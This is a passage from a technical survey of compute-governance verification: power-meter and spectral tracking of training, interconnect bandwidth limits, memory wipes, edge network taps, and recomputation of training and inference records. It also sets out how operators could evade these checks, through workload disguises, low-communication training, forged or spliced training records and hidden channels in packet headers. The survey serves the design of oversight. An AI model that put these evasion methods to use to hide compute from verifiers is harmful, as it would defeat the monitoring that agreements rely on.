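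So a verifier cannot multiply the odds by 32 for every flag. Two independent flags would raise them about a thousandfold, but a second flag caused by the same error as the first adds no evidence. The verifier needs to know how often a day of honest work triggers an alarm in that hall, which it can learn only by recording many such days there. A persistent error may need investigating only once, because inspectors can find out which program caused it and recognise that program's readings next time.

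### A probe on the supply cable

The operator's own software reports the chip's readings, so some researchers measure power from outside. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household power meter for 49 runs. Some of the methods they used to disguise workloads made the CPU work hard, which did not show up in the GPU's readings. The computer then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's reported power, compared with 68 to 80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work.

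Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a verifier could probably use much cheaper equipment.

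Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. When the classifier had learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises. For the other, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip of the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on one set of recordings, but it caused some on held-out recordings.

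Disguising the workload also slowed training by 28% to 69%. If a whole cluster slowed by the same amount, the 18-day training run described earlier would take 25 to 59 days.

These tests involved one chip, and the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts. A chatbot also spends much of its time generating answers token by token, and Kimpson included that phase in a later study on the same type of GPU. He recorded the work that the operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a classifier what training looks like. To hide other work, an operator then has to make it closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than just making it not look like training.

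The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, even with five types of disguise it had no examples of. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were flagged. Over a day of recordings, this rule caught all 188 episodes of one type of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and caused one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

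One event is too few to establish a rate. If the rate did hold, the hall's 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, far fewer than 880,000 but still more than inspectors could investigate. Kimpson's windows last five seconds and start one second apart, so neighbouring windows share most of their data, and three flags in a row are much weaker evidence than three independent flags would be.

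This method depends entirely on the reference recordings. If they leave out an honest activity, the alarm is on almost constantly while the chip is doing it. When the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The verifier will at least notice this problem. A corrupted reference is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss hidden training and still, like a good monitor, raise no alarms on declared work. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some bad references but not all. The verifier would have to supervise the recordings closely and probably repeat them whenever the operator changed its declared software.

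Kimpson used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat his detector. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that such adjustments could matter a great deal.

### One meter for the whole hall

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler than fitting and maintaining 10,000 probes, and it should show the rhythm of synchronised training. But the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated GPU or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of those whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

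They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also search for faint tones that drift:

1. Cut five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the resulting path stays on strong frequencies and avoids large jumps.
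4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score of a path is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the position (1 to 23) of the frequency chosen in frame $j$, and $L_j$ is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median frequency in that frame. Suppose a training rhythm appears at positions 8, 9 and 9 over three frames, with $L_j = 3$ each time. The path scores $(9 - 1)/3$, or about 2.7. Three random peaks of the same strength at positions 4, 15 and 7 would score $(9 - 19)/3$, or about −3.3, because the jumps between them total 19 positions. The software would find a better path through that noise, but rarely one that scores above the threshold of about 0.9.

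Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm varied widely. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so the once-a-second chip readings in the telemetry study would be too slow for this method.

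Tracking the hall's own training run would also require a faster meter. At 4 million tokens per step, each step takes about 0.4 seconds, so the meter would have to take at least five readings a second. Steps that short also fall outside the range of frequencies that the tracker searched. At 10 million tokens per step, each step would take about a second, so a verifier would have to choose the range to suit the cluster.

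False alarms are much more manageable when monitoring the whole building. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three a day.

### Watching for a day

Kimpson and colleagues tested 46 settings, covering eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. In 43 of them, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the training. The best disguise they found, a variant of one of the eight, hid 73% of five-minute windows.

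A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they combined the windows over a day. They compared each window with 5,000 simulated honest ones to get $p$, roughly the share of honest windows that score at least as high. They then converted it into a measure of evidence:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A window that only 1% of honest windows could match ($p = 0.01$) scores 5, and a typical honest window ($p = 0.5$) scores about 0.7. The test multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at the 1% level would be enough, but every ordinary window lowers the product.

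Of 200 simulated runs using the best disguise, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It was designed to have a 0.1% chance per day of flagging an honest data centre, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with that rate. Running the test for longer would probably not catch many more disguised runs, because the evidence did not grow on average for 25 of the 200.

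The 0.1% holds only if the time windows from an honest data centre are independent, an assumption that failed for the chip readings. A job that runs for weeks with a slightly suspicious rhythm would raise the product day after day. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this and say a verifier should calibrate the test on the data centre's own records.

Hiding this well also made training less efficient. In a small test, a language model with 30 million weights needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings. With 93% more computation, the 18-day run would take about 35 days. But the 70-billion-weight model is more than 2,000 times as large as the one tested, and nobody has shown that the increase would be the same.

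All the power traces in this study were simulated. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulation of inference themselves and did not check it against real traces. If the power use of real chatbots has a steadier rhythm than in the simulation, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. The figures are best read as predictions until someone repeats the work with power measurements from a real cluster.

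### Other work with a steady rhythm

The meter detects a periodic schedule, which workloads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that produced no trained model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and a chatbot whose requests arrived at regular intervals. Even classifiers that used more information than the tracker alone labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time.

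Batch inference is a likely source of such alarms. A company that tests a model on a million questions overnight may have all its chips process successive batches in sync. Some physics simulations could have the same effect. Each chip calculates its part of the simulated object, exchanges results with its neighbours and begins the next step. If a step takes about a second, the power may rise and fall much as it does in training.

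How much this matters depends on what the operator has declared. If a hall is supposed to be running only a chatbot, a strong rhythm is a good reason to ask questions, whatever its cause. The verifier would learn very little from the same rhythm at a laboratory that has declared physics simulations.

Permitted training causes a similar problem. An operator that is allowed to fine-tune models will produce a rhythm quite lawfully, and the verifier then has to find out how much training took place. Total energy looks like a natural measure, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how far it can go. They write the energy on the meter as

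$$E = rC + E_0$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $r$ the average energy per operation and $E_0$ the overhead for cooling and idle equipment. The verifier knows only $E$. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same total is consistent with very different amounts of work.

Calculations based on A100 measurements showed that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done at its declared settings. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The upper bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier had much more information and control, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. In the hall of 10,000 chips, 5.9% is about 425,000 chip-hours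 a month, so an operator would need roughly ten months to complete the 70-billion-weight training run in secret. Energy readings can therefore usefully limit hidden training, but only alongside other demanding checks.

### Timing the chip's answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that has no meter and trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with something else.

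An older Nvidia GPU, the T4, took 19 seconds on average to solve one kind of puzzle when it had no other work. It took 33 seconds while also running a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and 52 seconds while running one with 7 billion. Solving the puzzle takes a random search, so individual times vary widely, and even an otherwise idle chip would need more than 52 seconds about 7% of the time. The verifier would therefore have to average many solving times to tell whether the chip was doing other work. The puzzles also use power continuously and slow down the operator's legitimate work.

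A memory test is less disruptive. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the reply takes at least a third of a second longer. The test uses little power, but an honest operator has to give up most of the chip's memory while it runs.

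Monfared and colleagues ran only inference alongside their tests, so a slow answer shows that the chip is in use but not that it is training. They also set no thresholds and measured no rates of false alarms or missed detections. Their tests seem best suited to chips that an operator has declared idle, since any substantial use would contradict the declaration.

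## Limiting hardware so that it can serve models but not train them

A verifier that relies on power readings has to detect training while it is happening and then rule out a false alarm. The alternative is to change the hardware so that large training runs are too slow to be worth attempting, while inference is barely affected. Most proposals do this by slowing the network between chips.

An interconnect limit caps the data that each group of accelerators can exchange with the rest of the cluster. During training, copies of a model must repeatedly average their gradients over the interconnect, whereas copies that serve customers only receive questions and return answers.

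### Bandwidth for gradients and for text

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights. With a two-byte gradient for every weight, each training step produces 1.34 terabytes of gradients, which every copy of the model has to send and then receive in averaged form. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy has to send about 134 gigabytes a second and receive the same amount.

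For inference they assume a node of 72 GPUs, each processing 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the node's traffic is

$$72 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 \approx 1.4 \text{ million bytes per second}$$

or 1.4 MB/s. Training needs more than 90,000 times as much.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 H100s. They estimated that each group would communicate at 131 GB/s during training and 85 kB/s during inference, and suggested a limit of 125 kB/s in each direction. They chose this strict limit to slow training about a hundredfold even if the operator used the best techniques then known for reducing communication.

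A limit this low also makes loading a model too slow, and every honest operator has to load one. At 125 kB/s, loading Llama 405B onto the chips would take about 75 days. The verifier would have to allow an occasional fast transfer, perhaps once every 48 hours, and make sure that the operator used it only for an approved model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on to the chips.

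### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two nodes with two A100s each. When the nodes trained a model together, traffic between them averaged about 1 GB/s in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in others. Answering text prompts produced about 10 kB/s. They propose a limit of 1 MB/s for this setup.

Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks near 700 kB/s. Short videos needed less bandwidth because each one takes much longer to compute. But these nodes were very small. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, a 72-GPU rack generating images would peak at about 25 MB/s, and even the 1.4 MB/s estimated for text would exceed a 1 MB/s limit. A verifier would have to set a separate limit for each size of node and each kind of service.

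The researchers also tried to get around their own limit with DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the nodes average their changes. Averaging once every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which the monitoring software easily distinguished from inference traffic.

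The bursts were conspicuous partly because the nodes sent their data as fast as they could, and a more careful operator would send it slowly. The ordinary run's 10 terabytes take about an hour and a half to send at 2 GB/s, while the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes take 28 hours at a steady 1 MB/s. On these figures, a hard limit of 1 MB/s would slow the DiLoCo run by a factor of about 20, though compressing the data would reduce the delay.

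Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other drawbacks. Their monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its reports. It did not cover every channel through which data could leave a node. Even a secure limiter could not distinguish inference on one model from inference on another, or stop training that stayed inside a node. They also used small models and did not test the experiments that use much of an AI company's computing power. They consider the approach promising but their version unfit for real use.

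Enforcement would be stronger if the limit were moved out of the operator's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo built a limiter in 2026 that uses a data processing unit, a programmable network card with its own processor, to cap each server tray's traffic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a secure processor request permission from an outside authority before its chip connects to others. The permission could include a bandwidth limit. Large cloud companies already use their own network hardware and encryption, so fitting such a device into their data centres may be difficult.

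### How many chips to put behind each limit

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as a "fixed set", a small number of chips that have fast links to one another but that their owner cannot easily connect to other chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips abroad in such sets.

The set of chips has to be large enough to serve big models efficiently. Madhavan (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, argues that the computation needed to read prompts forces operators to split a current large model across chips even before they run out of memory. His employer, Lightmatter, sells fast interconnects, but DeepSeek's use of 320 GPUs to serve one model supports the point.

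Every fixed set can also work as a small training cluster. A rack of 72 B200s, working at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, could train the 70-billion-weight model in about three years without sending anything outside the rack. It could fine-tune that model on a customer's 100 million tokens in 11 minutes. So fixed sets are useful for stopping large training runs but not fine-tuning, and they would have to shrink as chips became faster.

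The company Lucid Computing proposes a more elaborate version in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. It would divide a data centre into racks just large enough to serve the biggest approved model, which the company assumes has 6 trillion weights. Each rack's traffic would be limited to 125 MB/s, which leaves room for images. Training takes several times as much memory per weight as inference, so training one copy of a model ten times larger would take 36 to 71 racks. These racks would have to exchange intermediate results constantly over the limited links. A router would also send every incoming request to a random rack, so no rack could reliably pass its results to the one that needed them next.

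Lucid Computing estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long as on an unrestricted cluster. An AI model produced this analysis, and nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. The calculation appears to use a rated speed that Nvidia's chips reach only with matrices containing many zeros. Correcting this would lower the estimate to about 175 times as long, which is still prohibitive. But the design does little to prevent the training of models that fit in a single rack, and Lucid Computing does not claim otherwise.

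### Training methods that need less communication

The main objection to interconnect limits is that training keeps needing less communication. An operator can average the copies less often, as in DiLoCo, and can compress what they exchange. The table shows how long the data transfers alone would take when training the 70-billion-weight model in the hall of 10,000 chips, if a full copy of the model fits behind each limited link. The training run has 3.75 million steps of 4 million tokens each, and its computation takes 18 days.

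| Method | 125 kB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging after every step | 133,000 years | 16,600 years | 133 years |
| Averaging every 500 steps | 266 years | 33 years | 97 days |
| Averaging every 500 steps, with data compressed 100-fold | 2.7 years | 4 months | 1 day |

With both techniques, the strictest limit would still delay this run by years, while Lucid Computing's limit would hardly delay it. Scher and Thiergart expected the techniques to work together. In their Llama example, making the exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller lowers the bandwidth that training needs to 13.1 MB/s. This is about 150 times what inference needs, down from 1.5 million times.

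The bottom row of the table is a pessimistic case for the verifier. The evidence that Scher and Thiergart cite for averaging every 500 steps comes mainly from a model with 150 million weights. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than ordinary training when its copies averaged every 125 steps, and worse still at 500. The evidence for hundredfold compression comes from fine-tuning, which may tolerate more error than training from scratch.

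More recent results show the same trade-off. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained small models over links of 100 megabits a second, or 12.5 MB/s. With eight copies averaging every 100 steps, DiLoCo kept the chips busy 36% of the time. Averaging every 500 steps raised this to 74%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.7. The paper's own method lets the chips keep computing while data is in transit, and it reached a given perplexity much sooner than DiLoCo. On a 1 MB/s link, DiLoCo averaging every 500 steps would keep the chips busy about 19% of the time if transfers took 12.5 times as long.

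AI companies have their own reasons to reduce communication between chips, since it lets them train across several sites or keep going when some chips fail. A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* in April 2026, and *LACCO*, on overlapping communication with computation, followed in November. A verifier should therefore expect these methods to improve even if nobody is trying to evade a treaty.

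*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that caps on the bandwidth leaving AI sites would probably be ineffective, because capable developers could evade them. It considers limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware more likely to work, and *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that their question is different, because they would restrict monitored chips to speeds far below those of an ordinary internet connection. Even so, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) seems right to recommend fixed sets only alongside measures that track total computation.

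### Reinforcement learning and memory wipes

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop because much of it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a hypothetical operator that generates answers on the 95% of its chips under verification and updates the model on the 5% it has hidden. The operator must then send the updated weights back to the verified chips over the limited links. If it could divide its model into independent parts of 3 gigabytes, each part would take about eight hours to arrive at 100 kB/s. The essay argues that reinforcement learning could probably tolerate that delay, so bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow it.

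A periodic memory wipe would erase such a model before the operator could use it. Amodo has tested a method, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*:

1. The verifier sends the server a random starting number, from which the server calculates enough data to fill its memory.
2. The verifier asks for the data at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.
3. The server can reply in time only if it has stored the data, since recalculating an entry would take too long. Memory full of this data has no room for a hidden model.
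4. The operator reloads the approved model.

The server has to fill all its memory at once, or the operator could move a hidden model from one part to another. Amodo first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and then ran tests on a server with H200s. From these tests, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours including the tray's disks. It expects less than one gibibyte to remain unwiped, which could still hold a model with about 500 million 16-bit weights.

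The essay calls for wipes every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. Larger models would not require such frequent wipes. The 70-billion-weight model takes 39 hours to arrive at 1 MB/s, so a daily wipe would always erase it before it finished arriving, and would take up only 3% of the day. But a 3-gigabyte part would arrive in 50 minutes. Whether wipes are practical therefore depends largely on whether operators can divide a capable model into small independent parts. If they can, the verifier would need other checks, such as taps that read the content of the traffic.

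### Chips built only for inference

Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the measures that need an early start, because designing new chips takes years. Companies already sell chips for inference, but that does not mean the chips can't train models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Amazon's Inferentia2 is nearly the same as its training chip, Trainium1, but has two interconnect ports instead of four. Synopsys' *A Bumblebee Moment for AI Silicon* describes a more specialised chip, Etched's Sohu, designed for inference on large language models.

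Removing the ability to train is difficult because the backward pass consists of matrix multiplications, which serving also requires. A designer could leave out the fast links and some of the memory, but many such chips could still train a small model, or a larger one slowly. Building the weights permanently into the circuits would prevent training, but the operator would need new chips for every new model.

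A whole building can also be restricted to inference. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research institute RAND, proposes sites with fixed software, limited connections and one-way data links, and describes them as feasible with current technology. RAND designed the sites to protect model weights from theft, so the design assumes the operator wants the restrictions to work.

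### The cost to scientific computing

Many simulations need fast networks for the same reason that training does. Suppose each node simulates a cube of air with 500 cells along each edge. After every step, the node has to send its neighbours the state of the cells on the cube's six faces. With ten 8-byte values per cell, that is 120 MB. The transfer takes two minutes at 1 MB/s, compared with about a hundredth of a second over the 100-gigabit link in the prototype. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take 139 days instead of 16 minutes.

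Jobs that fit on one node, which make up 85% of those on Perlmutter, would avoid this delay, but their users would still have to move data in and out of the node. A terabyte of results would take more than 11 days to transfer out at 1 MB/s. Lucid Computing's design would also make it harder for researchers to install new software, debug a program interactively or read directly from a data store. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any scientific work.

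Interconnect limits therefore suit halls that an operator reserves for serving models. A weapons laboratory could not accept these limits on a machine like El Capitan, and a university could not run a chatbot by day and weather forecasts by night in the same hall. Scientists would need separate clusters with fast networks, which could also train models, so the verifier would have to keep those clusters small or check what they compute another way.

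## Checking the computation by records and recomputation

A cluster with a fast network can train models, so a verifier that allows such a cluster has to check what it computes. The operator would record what the chips did, and the verifier would rerun parts of the work to see whether the results match the record. Unlike power readings, this check could establish which model the chips trained and on what data.

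### Weight snapshots and training records

Shavit set out the original version for AI agreements in 2023. During training, every chip holds some of the model's weights in its memory, and those weights are the product of everything the run has done so far. His scheme uses them as evidence:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the work and copies the weights. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.
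2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and stores it where the operator cannot change it. The operator keeps the copy.
3. For each snapshot, the operator supplies a training record. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
4. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the results.
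5. If the record holds up and explains the snapshot, the verifier checks whether the training it describes was allowed.

The comparison in step 4 is

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here $W_{i+k}$ is the recorded checkpoint, and $W'_{i+k}$ is the verifier's result after repeating $k$ training steps from checkpoint $W_i$. The double bars denote the overall size of the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the verifier will accept. To protect the operator's secrets, the rerun would take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.

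Inspectors would also have to examine some chips in person, to confirm that the operator still has them and has not tampered with the firmware. Suppose a hidden run uses 1,000 of the hall's 10,000 chips for a month, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. About 95% of those 1,000 chips will have saved at least one snapshot, so inspecting 24 of the hall's chips at random gives a 91% chance of finding a snapshot of the hidden run. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

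Scientific computing is a weak point of this scheme. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so he expected to exempt some chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could also check simulations by rerunning them. A physics program can save the state of its simulated object at intervals, and a verifier can repeat the calculation between two saved states. This would work in an open laboratory, but a weapons laboratory would be unlikely to share the states of a simulated warhead.

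### Forged training records

A false record might still pass the test. Shavit took the rerun method from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model. That test was meant to catch an impostor who has only the finished model and the unordered data. An operator breaking an agreement also knows the true training history, and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. In 2023, Shavit cited attacks that had fooled the original test even on the easier problem of catching an impostor.

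Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that a record is faithful and checking that it is unique. A record is faithful if running the declared work produces the declared results, which is the only part that reruns test. It is unique if nobody could in practice have produced such a record without doing that work.

An operator can forge a training record by joining records of different runs end to end. Suppose the 70-billion-weight run's 3.75 million steps are divided into 37,500 segments of 100 steps, and the operator has spliced the record at one point. Only the segment with the splice is false, so a verifier that reruns 375 segments has a 1% chance of choosing it. Measuring how much the weights changed in every segment takes less computation and works better here, because a splice usually produces an abrupt jump.

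Other forgeries make a false history lead to the right model by using specially chosen starting weights, invented data or a contrived data order. According to Baker and colleagues, Choi and colleagues proposed several defences in 2023 and tested some of them. The operator has to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order, which rules out any forgery that needs a particular sequence. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the data the record lists just before it, since models predict text better shortly after training on it.

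Reinforcement learning does not fit this defence well, because the model generates its own data during training and nobody can shuffle it in advance. The declared program can also be deceptive. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. A rerun would reproduce the result perfectly, so the verifier also has to check that the program really trains the model.

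Shavit left open how to prove that a forgery must be expensive, and Baker and colleagues still consider it unclear which tests would be sufficient. But the operator must commit to a record before knowing all the tests, which gives the verifier an advantage. A party that fears exposure might not risk a forgery, even if a perfect one is possible in theory.

### Taps at the edge of the cluster

Newer designs collect the evidence outside the chip, so they can work with hardware that has no suitable firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a gateway as the recording device, placed on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The reasoning is that secret work is of little use if its results cannot leave.

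The gateway contains a network tap, which copies the traffic and calculates hashes of it. The verifier receives only these hashes. The gateway also replaces spare fields in the packets' headers, where an operator could hide messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

Cankaya's system overview, from June 2026, builds a complete procedure around such taps. For a customer's question to a chatbot in the hall, it would work like this:

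1. The question enters and the answer leaves through a tapped cable. The tap hashes the passing traffic in groups of packets, without knowing which customer they belong to.
2. The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a declaration of what it was, for example an answer from a particular model.
3. Days or months later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random.
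4. The operator sends the matching traffic, the model and its settings to a small second cluster in the same building. This cluster has no ordinary outside connection, and both sides watch it.
5. Computers in the second cluster check that the traffic matches the hashes, then run the declared work again.
6. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
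7. Computers belonging to the different parties compare their verdicts. If these agree, the result leaves the room. It is a bare pass, or a failure that identifies only the suspicious hashes.

The operator cannot rewrite the traffic after learning which part the verifier has chosen, because the hashes would no longer match. If it cannot produce matching traffic, it fails the check outright. But a rerun that gives a different answer needs investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers disagree, only the fact that they disagreed leaves, and that can reveal one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate. In this design neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can check what those chips send out, but both must be able to inspect the simple optical parts that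 copy the signals and to watch the site for tampering.

What a tap can record depends on where it is placed. Taps at the edge of the building can record questions, answers and files, but not the gradients of a training run, which stay inside. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers, but a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so these taps could keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues also say that establishing from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

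Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred accelerators when the declared use is inference. A group of 256 accelerators working alone would need nearly two years to train the 70-billion-weight model, and groups that cooperated would have to send their gradients past the taps. A declared training run needs a larger boundary, perhaps around the whole cluster, or taps on the internal network.

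Some of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use commercial taps, and researchers at Rice University have used a reprogrammable switch to build a fast device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The gateway has only been simulated in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The second cluster and the full procedure are still only designs, although researchers have separately tested rerunning inference.

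### Checking one segment in a thousand

The verifier can afford reruns because it needs only a random sample. If it checks each segment of the log with probability $q$, and $m$ segments break the rule, the chance of missing them all is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^m$$

If it checks 0.1% of segments and 3,000 break the rule, the chance of missing all of them is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%.

In the hall of 10,000 chips, suppose a segment is one minute of work by one eight-chip node. A 30-day month has 54 million segments, so the verifier reruns 54,000, which would occupy about ten similar chips all month. The 3,000 forbidden segments amount to 400 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the 70-billion-weight training run. The verifier would almost certainly catch an operator that disguised the full run as permitted work in its log. But a forbidden fine-tuning job of 29 chip-hours covers only about 217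 segments, and the verifier would miss it about 80% of the time.

Cankaya fixes the number of checks instead of the share of records checked. With 3,000 checks, a verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. This requires much less checking for a large operator but is also more lenient. In the hall, 0.1% of a month's work is 7,200 chip-hours, enough for about 250 of those fine-tuning jobs.

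The 5% figure assumes that the log is complete and that every check is reliable. Sampling cannot find work that was never logged. If a rerun detects only half of the violations it examines, the chance of missing all 3,000 rises from 5% to 22%. A reliable check must also pass honest work. If one in 10,000 reruns of honest work failed, inspectors would get about five false alarms a month from the hall, which they could probably handle.

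### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Rerunning a computation correctly can still give a different result, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions matters. In the standard 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 twice still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and a GPU splits these sums among many parallel units. A different split can change the last digits of the result, and sometimes the model's next word.

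*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that much of this variation is predictable. The order of addition usually depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). Cankaya ran ordinary inference software on rented Nvidia GPUs and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever he kept the conditions the same, even on different cards of the same model at two cloud companies. A major software update, however, changed the AI model's internal values by 1–5%.

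He found truly unpredictable results only in some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. The software running those models let parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, which varied from run to run.

An operator that avoids this kind of addition can make its inference repeatable by recording five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
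- the software versions
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the extra record is one whole number per pass.

The verifier can recompute the results on different chips. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. In one test of the model's attention calculations, the program matched all 71 million values he compared. He estimates that rechecking 3,200 requests a day to a much larger model would take at least 30 server processors. A sample of that size has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its requests.

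Checking exact rounding can also help expose hidden work. If an operator slips undeclared requests into a batch, the larger batch may change the rounding of the declared answers. But Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected rounding when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The average prompt in the usage data he cites is about 5,400 tokens, so this test would often miss requests hidden while the model is reading prompts. It should work better while the model is generating answers.

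Cankaya's experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. In training, the backward pass often uses the unpredictable kind of addition. Developers can replace it, as Cankaya says DeepSeek did for its V4 model. Exact reruns of large training runs therefore look possible, but his work does not demonstrate them.

Another option is for operators to switch to integer arithmetic, since whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results this way across different hardware, including for one frontier model, but operators would have to adopt new inference software. A less drastic option is to keep ordinary arithmetic and fix the order of additions. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced the chips' output by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims that its own version reduces output very little.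 If the order is the same for every batch size, though, the answers no longer provide evidence of how many requests the chip was processing.

### What a tolerance can hide

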